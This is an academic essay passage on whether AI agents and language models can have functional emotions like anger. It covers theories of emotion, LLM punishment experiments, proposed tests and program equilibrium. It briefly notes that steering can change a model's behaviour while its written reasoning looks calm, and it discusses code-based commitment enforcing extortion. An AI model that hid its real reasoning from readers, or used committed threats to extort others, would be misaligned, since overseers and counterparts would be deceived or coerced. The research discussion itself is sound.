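Any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour, so these experiments need random directions for comparison. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* by removing directions from two small Qwen models that were judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Removing emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random ones with a matched effect on the models' activity. The emotion directions therefore had a small effect beyond that of the disturbance itself.

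### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by these representations, whether or not Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross object that an emotion does more than influence what someone says. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They think Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, which is not the same as having the states those concepts describe. They also doubt that a consistent vector for each emotion resembles human emotion, because brain activity varies widely between instances of the same emotion.

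Goldenberg and Gross base part of their argument on the fact that a model performs the same fixed sequence of operations on every token. But the weight the model gives to each earlier token depends on the text, so an active "afraid" vector could in principle narrow its attention. Goldenberg and Gross offer no measurements showing that it doesn't. Their point about duration is stronger, since Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no persistent emotional state.

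The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more willing to accept a functional definition. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, she points out that people talk about a laptop's memory without supposing that the laptop experiences remembering. She still thinks a different word than "emotion" would have caused less confusion, but admits that a better one is hard to find.

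## Whether a learned retaliatory policy is anger or only a strategy

The dispute over "functional emotions" depends on what an emotion is, which philosophers and psychologists also disagree about. If an agent has learned to harm anyone who cheats it, that disposition counts as anger under some theories but not under others, which require something more, such as a body, a sense of having been wronged or the right kind of history.

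### What makes a state anger

Functionalists define an emotion by what it does. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) imagine alien scientists visiting Earth with no concept of conscious experience. To explain how people and animals behave, the aliens would have to assume internal states, some of which would roughly match our emotions. Adolphs and Andler set feelings aside for practical reasons, much as researchers study vision without first explaining what seeing is like.

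In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) list signs that would identify an emotional state even in an insect. The state varies in strength, is positive or negative, outlasts its trigger and carries over into other situations. Many different events can cause it, and it has many effects at once. They add that a robot could imitate the expressions of emotion convincingly without having such a state, though engineers may one day be able to build an approximation of one.

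In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, the philosopher Scarantino builds on the psychologist Nico Frijda's idea that an emotion is a tendency to act that takes priority over a person's other goals. The tendency draws attention, interrupts other activities and persists when interrupted. In anger, the tendency is to attack, and its function is to remove an obstruction in response to an offence. The person can still control it. A man whose boss insults him may let the urge pass because he values his career, or he may write a letter of complaint the next day. For Scarantino, the letter is an emotional action only if some of the urge remains when he writes it.

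This definition excludes some standard examples of emotional commitment. Scarantino says that a man who turns down an affair because he expects to feel guilty is not acting emotionally, since the expected guilt is just one more consideration in his reasoning. The same could be true of a trustee who returns the money because keeping it would make her feel guilty. Some of what economists model as emotional commitment may therefore be calculation that counts feelings among the payoffs.

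Emotion Researcher's *A Science of Emotion without Feelings* raises a problem for functionalism. Once a computational model has explained behaviour through its variables, the word "emotion" may be redundant, and perhaps only feelings could justify keeping it. In the frustration model, for example, a responder's expectations, blame and sensitivity to anger already determine whether she refuses. A functionalist can answer that explaining what a state consists of doesn't make it any less real.

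William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of bodily changes. He asked readers to imagine rage without a flushed face, clenched teeth or any impulse to act, and thought that only a cold judgement would remain. If he was right, a program without a body cannot be angry. But Scarantino points out that some emotions, such as guilt over forgetting a friend's birthday, seem to involve no distinctive bodily change. Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude has emotions, but they don't think that lacking a body or feelings rules them out. They compare the case to a frightened crowd, where fear is spread over many people but still narrows the group's attention and speeds up its decisions.

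Scarantino also objects to a more recent bodily theory by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, in which an unpleasant emotion includes a command to get rid of the feeling. Someone afraid of a tiger could then satisfy the command by taking a calming pill, but fear makes people get away from the tiger. The same objection applies to anger. If an angry man wanted only to stop feeling angry, he could take a sedative, and whoever had cheated him would have no reason to fear retaliation.

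A body may also matter because, as Zare argues, regulating it makes good and bad outcomes matter to a creature. A language model that gives up 9 points to punish someone loses nothing it needs. This is a serious objection to treating the model's punishment as a sacrifice. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model's threats could work, because a threat deters if the agent reliably carries it out, whatever the agent loses by doing so.

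Philosophers such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that emotions are judgements. On this view, to be angry is to judge that someone has wronged you, which explains why a man who has been shoved calms down when he learns that the other person tripped. Critics usually reply that emotions can persist without the matching judgement. Someone with a phobia may know that a snake is harmless and still avoid it.

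Scarantino also argues that judgements and desires are not enough for emotion. He imagines a soldier trained not to feel fear and a bank worker who meet an escaped tiger and have the same beliefs and the same desire to get away. The soldier remembers where the exit is and picks up a child on the way. The bank worker forgets where it is, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger and tramples the child. Only the bank worker acts emotionally. Similarly, two responders could both judge an offer of 1 euro insulting, but one could refuse it in a fury and the other on principle.

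The sense of being wronged still matters in Scarantino's theory, because responding to offences is part of anger's function. The pricing algorithms' price wars would not count as anger on this theory, because favours trigger them too.

According to the argument from history, a state might be anger only if it has the right origin, just as a skin condition is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a chemical can produce exactly the same condition. Adolphs and Andler repeat this sunburn example, which comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp tied emotions to particular brain systems that mammals have inherited. Adolphs and Andler object that this approach makes little sense of emotions in octopuses, robots or aliens, and they allow that the relevant history can be "natural or engineered". Scarantino defines an emotion's function by the past effects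 that explain why some process selected it, and accepts cultural as well as natural selection, so neither this view nor Adolphs and Andler's rules out training as the relevant history.

Knowing an agent's history also does little to help predict what it will do next. If an exact copy of an angry man came into existence by chance, it would have no history, but it would hit just as hard. Someone deciding whether to cheat an agent needs to know if it will retaliate, so a functional definition of anger is the most useful one for judging threats.

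### Three agents that retaliate

Suppose three agents have each just been betrayed in the final round of a game. Each can give up 1 point to make the betrayer lose 3, but would gain nothing by doing so.

One agent is a tit-for-tat program that harms anyone who harmed it on the previous move. Retaliating loses it a point, but no step in the program compares that loss with anything.

Another is a neural network that learned to punish through reinforcement learning, in long games where punishment made betrayers cooperate again. Its designers have since fixed its weights, so it computes an action from the record of the game in the same way every time. If its training never included a final round, it too will probably give up the point. Its rule may be subtler than tit-for-tat, but it can't revise the rule when the game is about to end.

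The program and the network are both committed to retaliation, and neither needs an emotion for that. In Scarantino's theory, an emotional tendency takes priority over other considerations, but in these systems nothing competes with retaliation. Scarantino counts some reflexes as emotional, such as recoiling from an object that suddenly looms up, but only if the reflex shares its goal with a tendency that can take priority in this way. A tit-for-tat program has no such tendency.

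Fessler and Quintelier would probably not call the program committed, since they define commitment as choosing one of several courses of action and sticking to it. By their definition, the person who deployed the program made the commitment. That person still faces a commitment problem, because the betrayer can ask them to switch the program off, and they may have good reason to agree.

The third agent is a language model that reasons before each move. Its weights are usually fixed too, but fixed weights alone do not commit an agent that can write out the problem before it acts. The model may reason that the game is over and that punishing would lose it a point and gain it nothing, and so leave the betrayer alone. A betrayer who expects this can cheat safely. The commitment problem therefore returns, and only something that keeps the model willing to punish despite this reasoning, such as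 a principle, an instruction or a state like anger, can solve it.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning, all since replaced by newer ones. In two of the games, a model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model or with someone else. Each game had only one round, so punishing could not earn the model better treatment later. The table shows how often the models punished in 100 trials.

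| Models without and with reasoning | Punished a player who wronged the model | Punished a player who wronged someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 13% and 4% | 98% and 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 74% | 100% and 81% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 90% and 79% | 95% and 100% |

In all three pairs, the model that reasoned punished less on its own behalf, as one would expect if calculation weakens retaliation. But most of the reasoning models still punished often, and reasoning did not reduce punishment in every game. In the ultimatum game, DeepSeek R1 demanded at least 22% of the sum on average, compared with 10% for V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished less on its own behalf when it reasoned at length, but it punished more in the other two punishment games.

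The models in each pair in the table differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so reasoning may not have caused the differences in their behavior. Li and Shirado tested its effect on cooperation more directly by having GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game with and without step-by-step reasoning. It cooperated in 96% of trials when it decided at once and in 33% when it reasoned in 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", so some of the selfishness may have come from how it framed the problem.

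GPT-4o punished wrongs to others in 98% of trials and wrongs to itself in 13%, which is also evidence against the idea that a model punishes because it has been hurt. Zare distinguishes anger at a slight to oneself from indignation at a broken norm, and GPT-4o's behaviour looks more like indignation, or like a learned rule about fairness.

A reasoning model could also use external reminders. Fessler and Quintelier describe an alcoholic, demoted for drinking, who sticks the demotion letter on his liquor cabinet so that seeing it revives his shame. A diary entry about a betrayal could work similarly for a language model, though it is as easy to remove as the letter.

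### Tests that could separate anger from strategy

The simplest test for anger is whether an agent retaliates even when retaliation is unprofitable. Passing this test rules out a well-informed, selfish strategist, but few other explanations. The tit-for-tat program passes, as does an agent designed to be envious. A language model may also punish on principle or because it has misread the rules.

Failing the test doesn't rule out anger either, since the insulted employee who keeps quiet to protect his career may be furious. Some angry acts don't harm the other person at all. People stab a photograph of an enemy or kick a door, and *Voodoo Dolls and Angry Lions* argues that emotions are central to explaining such acts. If an agent did something similarly pointless after a betrayal, its behavior would be harder to explain as strategy than if it had punished the betrayer.

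A second kind of evidence is spillover into unrelated decisions. Anderson and Adolphs describe an experiment in which honeybees responded more pessimistically to ambiguous smells after researchers shook them vigorously. This suggests that the shaking put the bees into a state that affected more than their response to being shaken. A strategy for dealing with a cheat, by contrast, should affect only how the agent treats that cheat and others like it.

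Researchers could test an artificial agent for anger by having one player betray it and then giving it decisions unrelated to the betrayal, such as whether to bet on a coin toss or how harshly to judge someone else's parking offence. Goldenberg and Gross note that anger makes people more sensitive to norm violations, so an angry agent should judge the offence more harshly. Deciding whether to trust strangers would be a poor test, because an agent that has just met a cheat has good reason to think that cheats are common.

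With a language model, spillover could also come from the text, since a harsh judgement may simply be a likely continuation of a page about treachery. Researchers could check this by having the model read about the same betrayal happening to someone else. If its later judgements were equally harsh, the story would be as good an explanation as any reaction of the model's own. Even spillover that did come from the model's own reaction would not make the agent's threats more credible, because harshness towards bystanders doesn't deter the person who might cheat the agent.

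Resistance to a good argument for stopping is more direct evidence of commitment, because a betrayer who can talk will make that argument. Researchers could show the agent that punishing loses it a point and gains it nothing, then ask it to check the calculation. If it calculates correctly and still punishes, it has shown that recalculating the payoffs doesn't stop it from retaliating. But it should also respond to equally good arguments in other decisions, because otherwise it may just be bad at acting on arguments.

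Varying how many points an agent must give up to punish a betrayer would help distinguish anger from a rigid rule. In the frustration model, a responder gives up points to harm somebody only while she values the harm more than the points. If an angry agent values each point the betrayer loses at half a point, it would give up to 1.50 points to take away 3. A worse betrayal should raise that limit, and an apology might lower it. A program that always punishes would give up any number of points after any betrayal. However, a carefully graded principle of justice could produce the same pattern as anger, and this test could not distinguish the two.

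Researchers could also look at how the agent reasons. Scarantino notes that people experiencing an emotion gather less information and process it with more bias. If a model solved a problem correctly when nobody had cheated it, but overlooked what it would lose by retaliating when the same payoffs followed a betrayal, that would resemble anger taking priority over other goals. Goldenberg and Gross ask for evidence of this kind, including changes in attention and processing speed. But the model's written reasoning might not reveal the change, because steering experiments have altered a model's behaviour while its written reasoning stayed calm.

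The remaining test is whether one internal state causes many responses. Anger may lead a person to refuse an offer, speak sharply, remember old insults and take more risks. In an artificial agent, each of these could be a separate habit. Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that appears after different kinds of betrayal, then suppress it. If refusals, hostile messages and costly punishment all became rarer while the agent still did arithmetic as well as before, these behaviors would probably have a common cause.

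That cause might still be a belief. An agent that expects its partner to cheat again has reason to refuse offers, write warnings and punish. Researchers could ask the agent to predict the partner's next move with and without the pattern suppressed. If suppression stopped the retaliation but left the prediction unchanged, the pattern would be doing something other than storing an expectation. Its other effects would show how closely it resembled anger. Zare warns that changing behaviour by altering a representation shows only that the representation has some causal role, not that it coordinates attention, memory and readiness to act the way an emotion does.

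This test also includes whether the state persists after its trigger ends. Anderson and Adolphs report that after researchers briefly activated certain neurons in male fruit flies, the flies kept singing their courtship song for minutes. Researchers could similarly steer a model briefly and check whether the state lasts after they stop. They would have to keep the words written during steering out of later prompts, because the model could recreate the state by reading them.

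An agent that passed all these tests would have something very close to anger's causal role, and a functionalist would have little reason not to call it anger. James would still ask whether the agent felt anything, which none of the tests could establish.

### Training as a substitute for selection

One mark of emotional commitment is that it benefits the agent on average by changing how others behave. Natural selection could have given people such dispositions, but training can give them to an artificial agent only if it rewards the agent for this effect on others.

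Suppose researchers train a responder in the ultimatum game over 10 euros. If the proposer always offers 1 euro, the agent learns to accept, because accepting earns 1 euro and refusing earns nothing. If the proposer instead plays ten rounds and raises his offer to 4 euros after two refusals, accepting every offer earns 10 euros, while refusing the first two earns 32. The agent can then learn to refuse because its refusals change the offers. But if the researchers pay it 2 euros for each refusal, it learns to refuse regardless of how this affects anyone. The agents that learned to punish each other for eating forbidden berries received this kind of direct reward.

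Responders that learned to refuse because refusing raised offers might behave identically to responders that learned to refuse because the designers rewarded refusal itself, so researchers would need the training record to tell them apart. By Scarantino's definition, only the first group's refusals would have a function much like anger's, even if the second group's later happened to deter someone.

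In the ten-round example, refusing an offer brings rewards in later rounds, which is closer to Trivers's theory of reciprocity than to commitment between strangers. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a much harder time discovering commitment between strangers, because it credits an action with the rewards that come afterwards. Once a stranger has offered 1 euro, accepting earns 1 euro and refusing earns nothing. An agent known to refuse low offers benefits when other strangers offer it 4 euros, which it has no reason to refuse. Its refusals therefore never get credit for the better offers.

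Natural selection avoids this difficulty because it acts on an individual's total success. It can favour a responder who loses money every time she refuses, if enough strangers recognise that she is committed. A training method that kept or discarded whole agents according to their total reward could do the same, if other players could recognise which agents were committed. A method that calculates how an agent's policy changes its partners might also work. LOLA does this for the partners' learning.

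Language models can copy an angry disposition from human text without being trained on the results of retaliation. In pretraining, a model gets the same score for predicting a furious customer's words whether or not the customer gets a refund. Selection may have produced the disposition in people, but the model copies it regardless of whether it succeeds. People also pass on stories of revenge because they enjoy them, even though the revenge may ruin the avenger.

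Selection would tend to remove a temper that did its owner too much harm, but copying can preserve it. A model might therefore retaliate when a story's plot would require it and give way when a real person would hold firm. The copied temper could still deter a cheat who recognised it. If later training rewarded the model for the better treatment that resulted, the disposition would have its own history of success.

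### Commitment through readable code

Artificial agents may have no need of emotions to make commitments. People have to guess each other's dispositions from faces and reputations, but one program can read another's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma that players play only once. Each player submits a program that reads both programs and then chooses a move. Suppose both players submit this one:

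if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect

With Frank's payoffs, both programs cooperate and each player earns 4. If one player submits any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 2, so neither can gain by switching. The threat to defect is credible because the players can't change their programs after submitting them.

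Tennenholtz extended the result to other games and to more players. Programs of this kind can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what that player could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff, even if the outcome is very unequal. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose one program cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates, as long as each confirms that the other's code is the agreed one. The first player then averages 4.80 and the second 2.40. The second player accepts this because any other program would earn at most 2. Like a known temper, readable code can therefore enforce extortion as well as fair cooperation.

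Letting programs read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that players can still submit programs that always make the same move, so the equilibria of the original game remain. If both programs always defect, neither player gains by changing only their own program.

Requiring an identical program is also fragile, because an extra space in one file would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. It is somewhat like tit-for-tat, but it copies a simulated move instead of a past one. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulation happens to cooperate outright, and each simulation back up the chain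 copies that cooperation. If the probability is 5%, this takes about 20 steps on average.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs relying on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the most successful programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models may now be better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

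A language model's disposition is much harder to read than a short program. Another agent could check that two files of weights are identical, so copies of one model with the same prompt could use Tennenholtz's rule. But nobody can yet determine from a model's billions of weights whether it will retaliate. The other agent would also need proof that the file it inspected was the one running.

With enforceable contracts, nobody needs to read anyone's code. Suppose the trustee in the trust game has 6 euros, has promised to return 4 and has left a deposit of 5 with a third party, who keeps it if she breaks her promise. If she keeps the 6 euros, she loses the deposit and is only 1 euro ahead. If she returns the 4, she is 2 euros ahead, so even a trustee who feels no guilt keeps her word. Fessler and Quintelier argue that evidence of such outside penalties is more reliable than evidence of feelings.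 Kramár's Diplomacy agents also won far more often with binding contracts than without, although they had nothing resembling guilt.

Contracts work only for breaches that the parties foresaw and that a third party can verify. The stranger who finds Frank's envelope of cash has signed no contract, and an insult may not break any written rule. People can feel anger or guilt about wrongs that nobody listed in advance, so an artificial agent might still benefit from something like these emotions when it deals with people who cannot read its code or take it to court.
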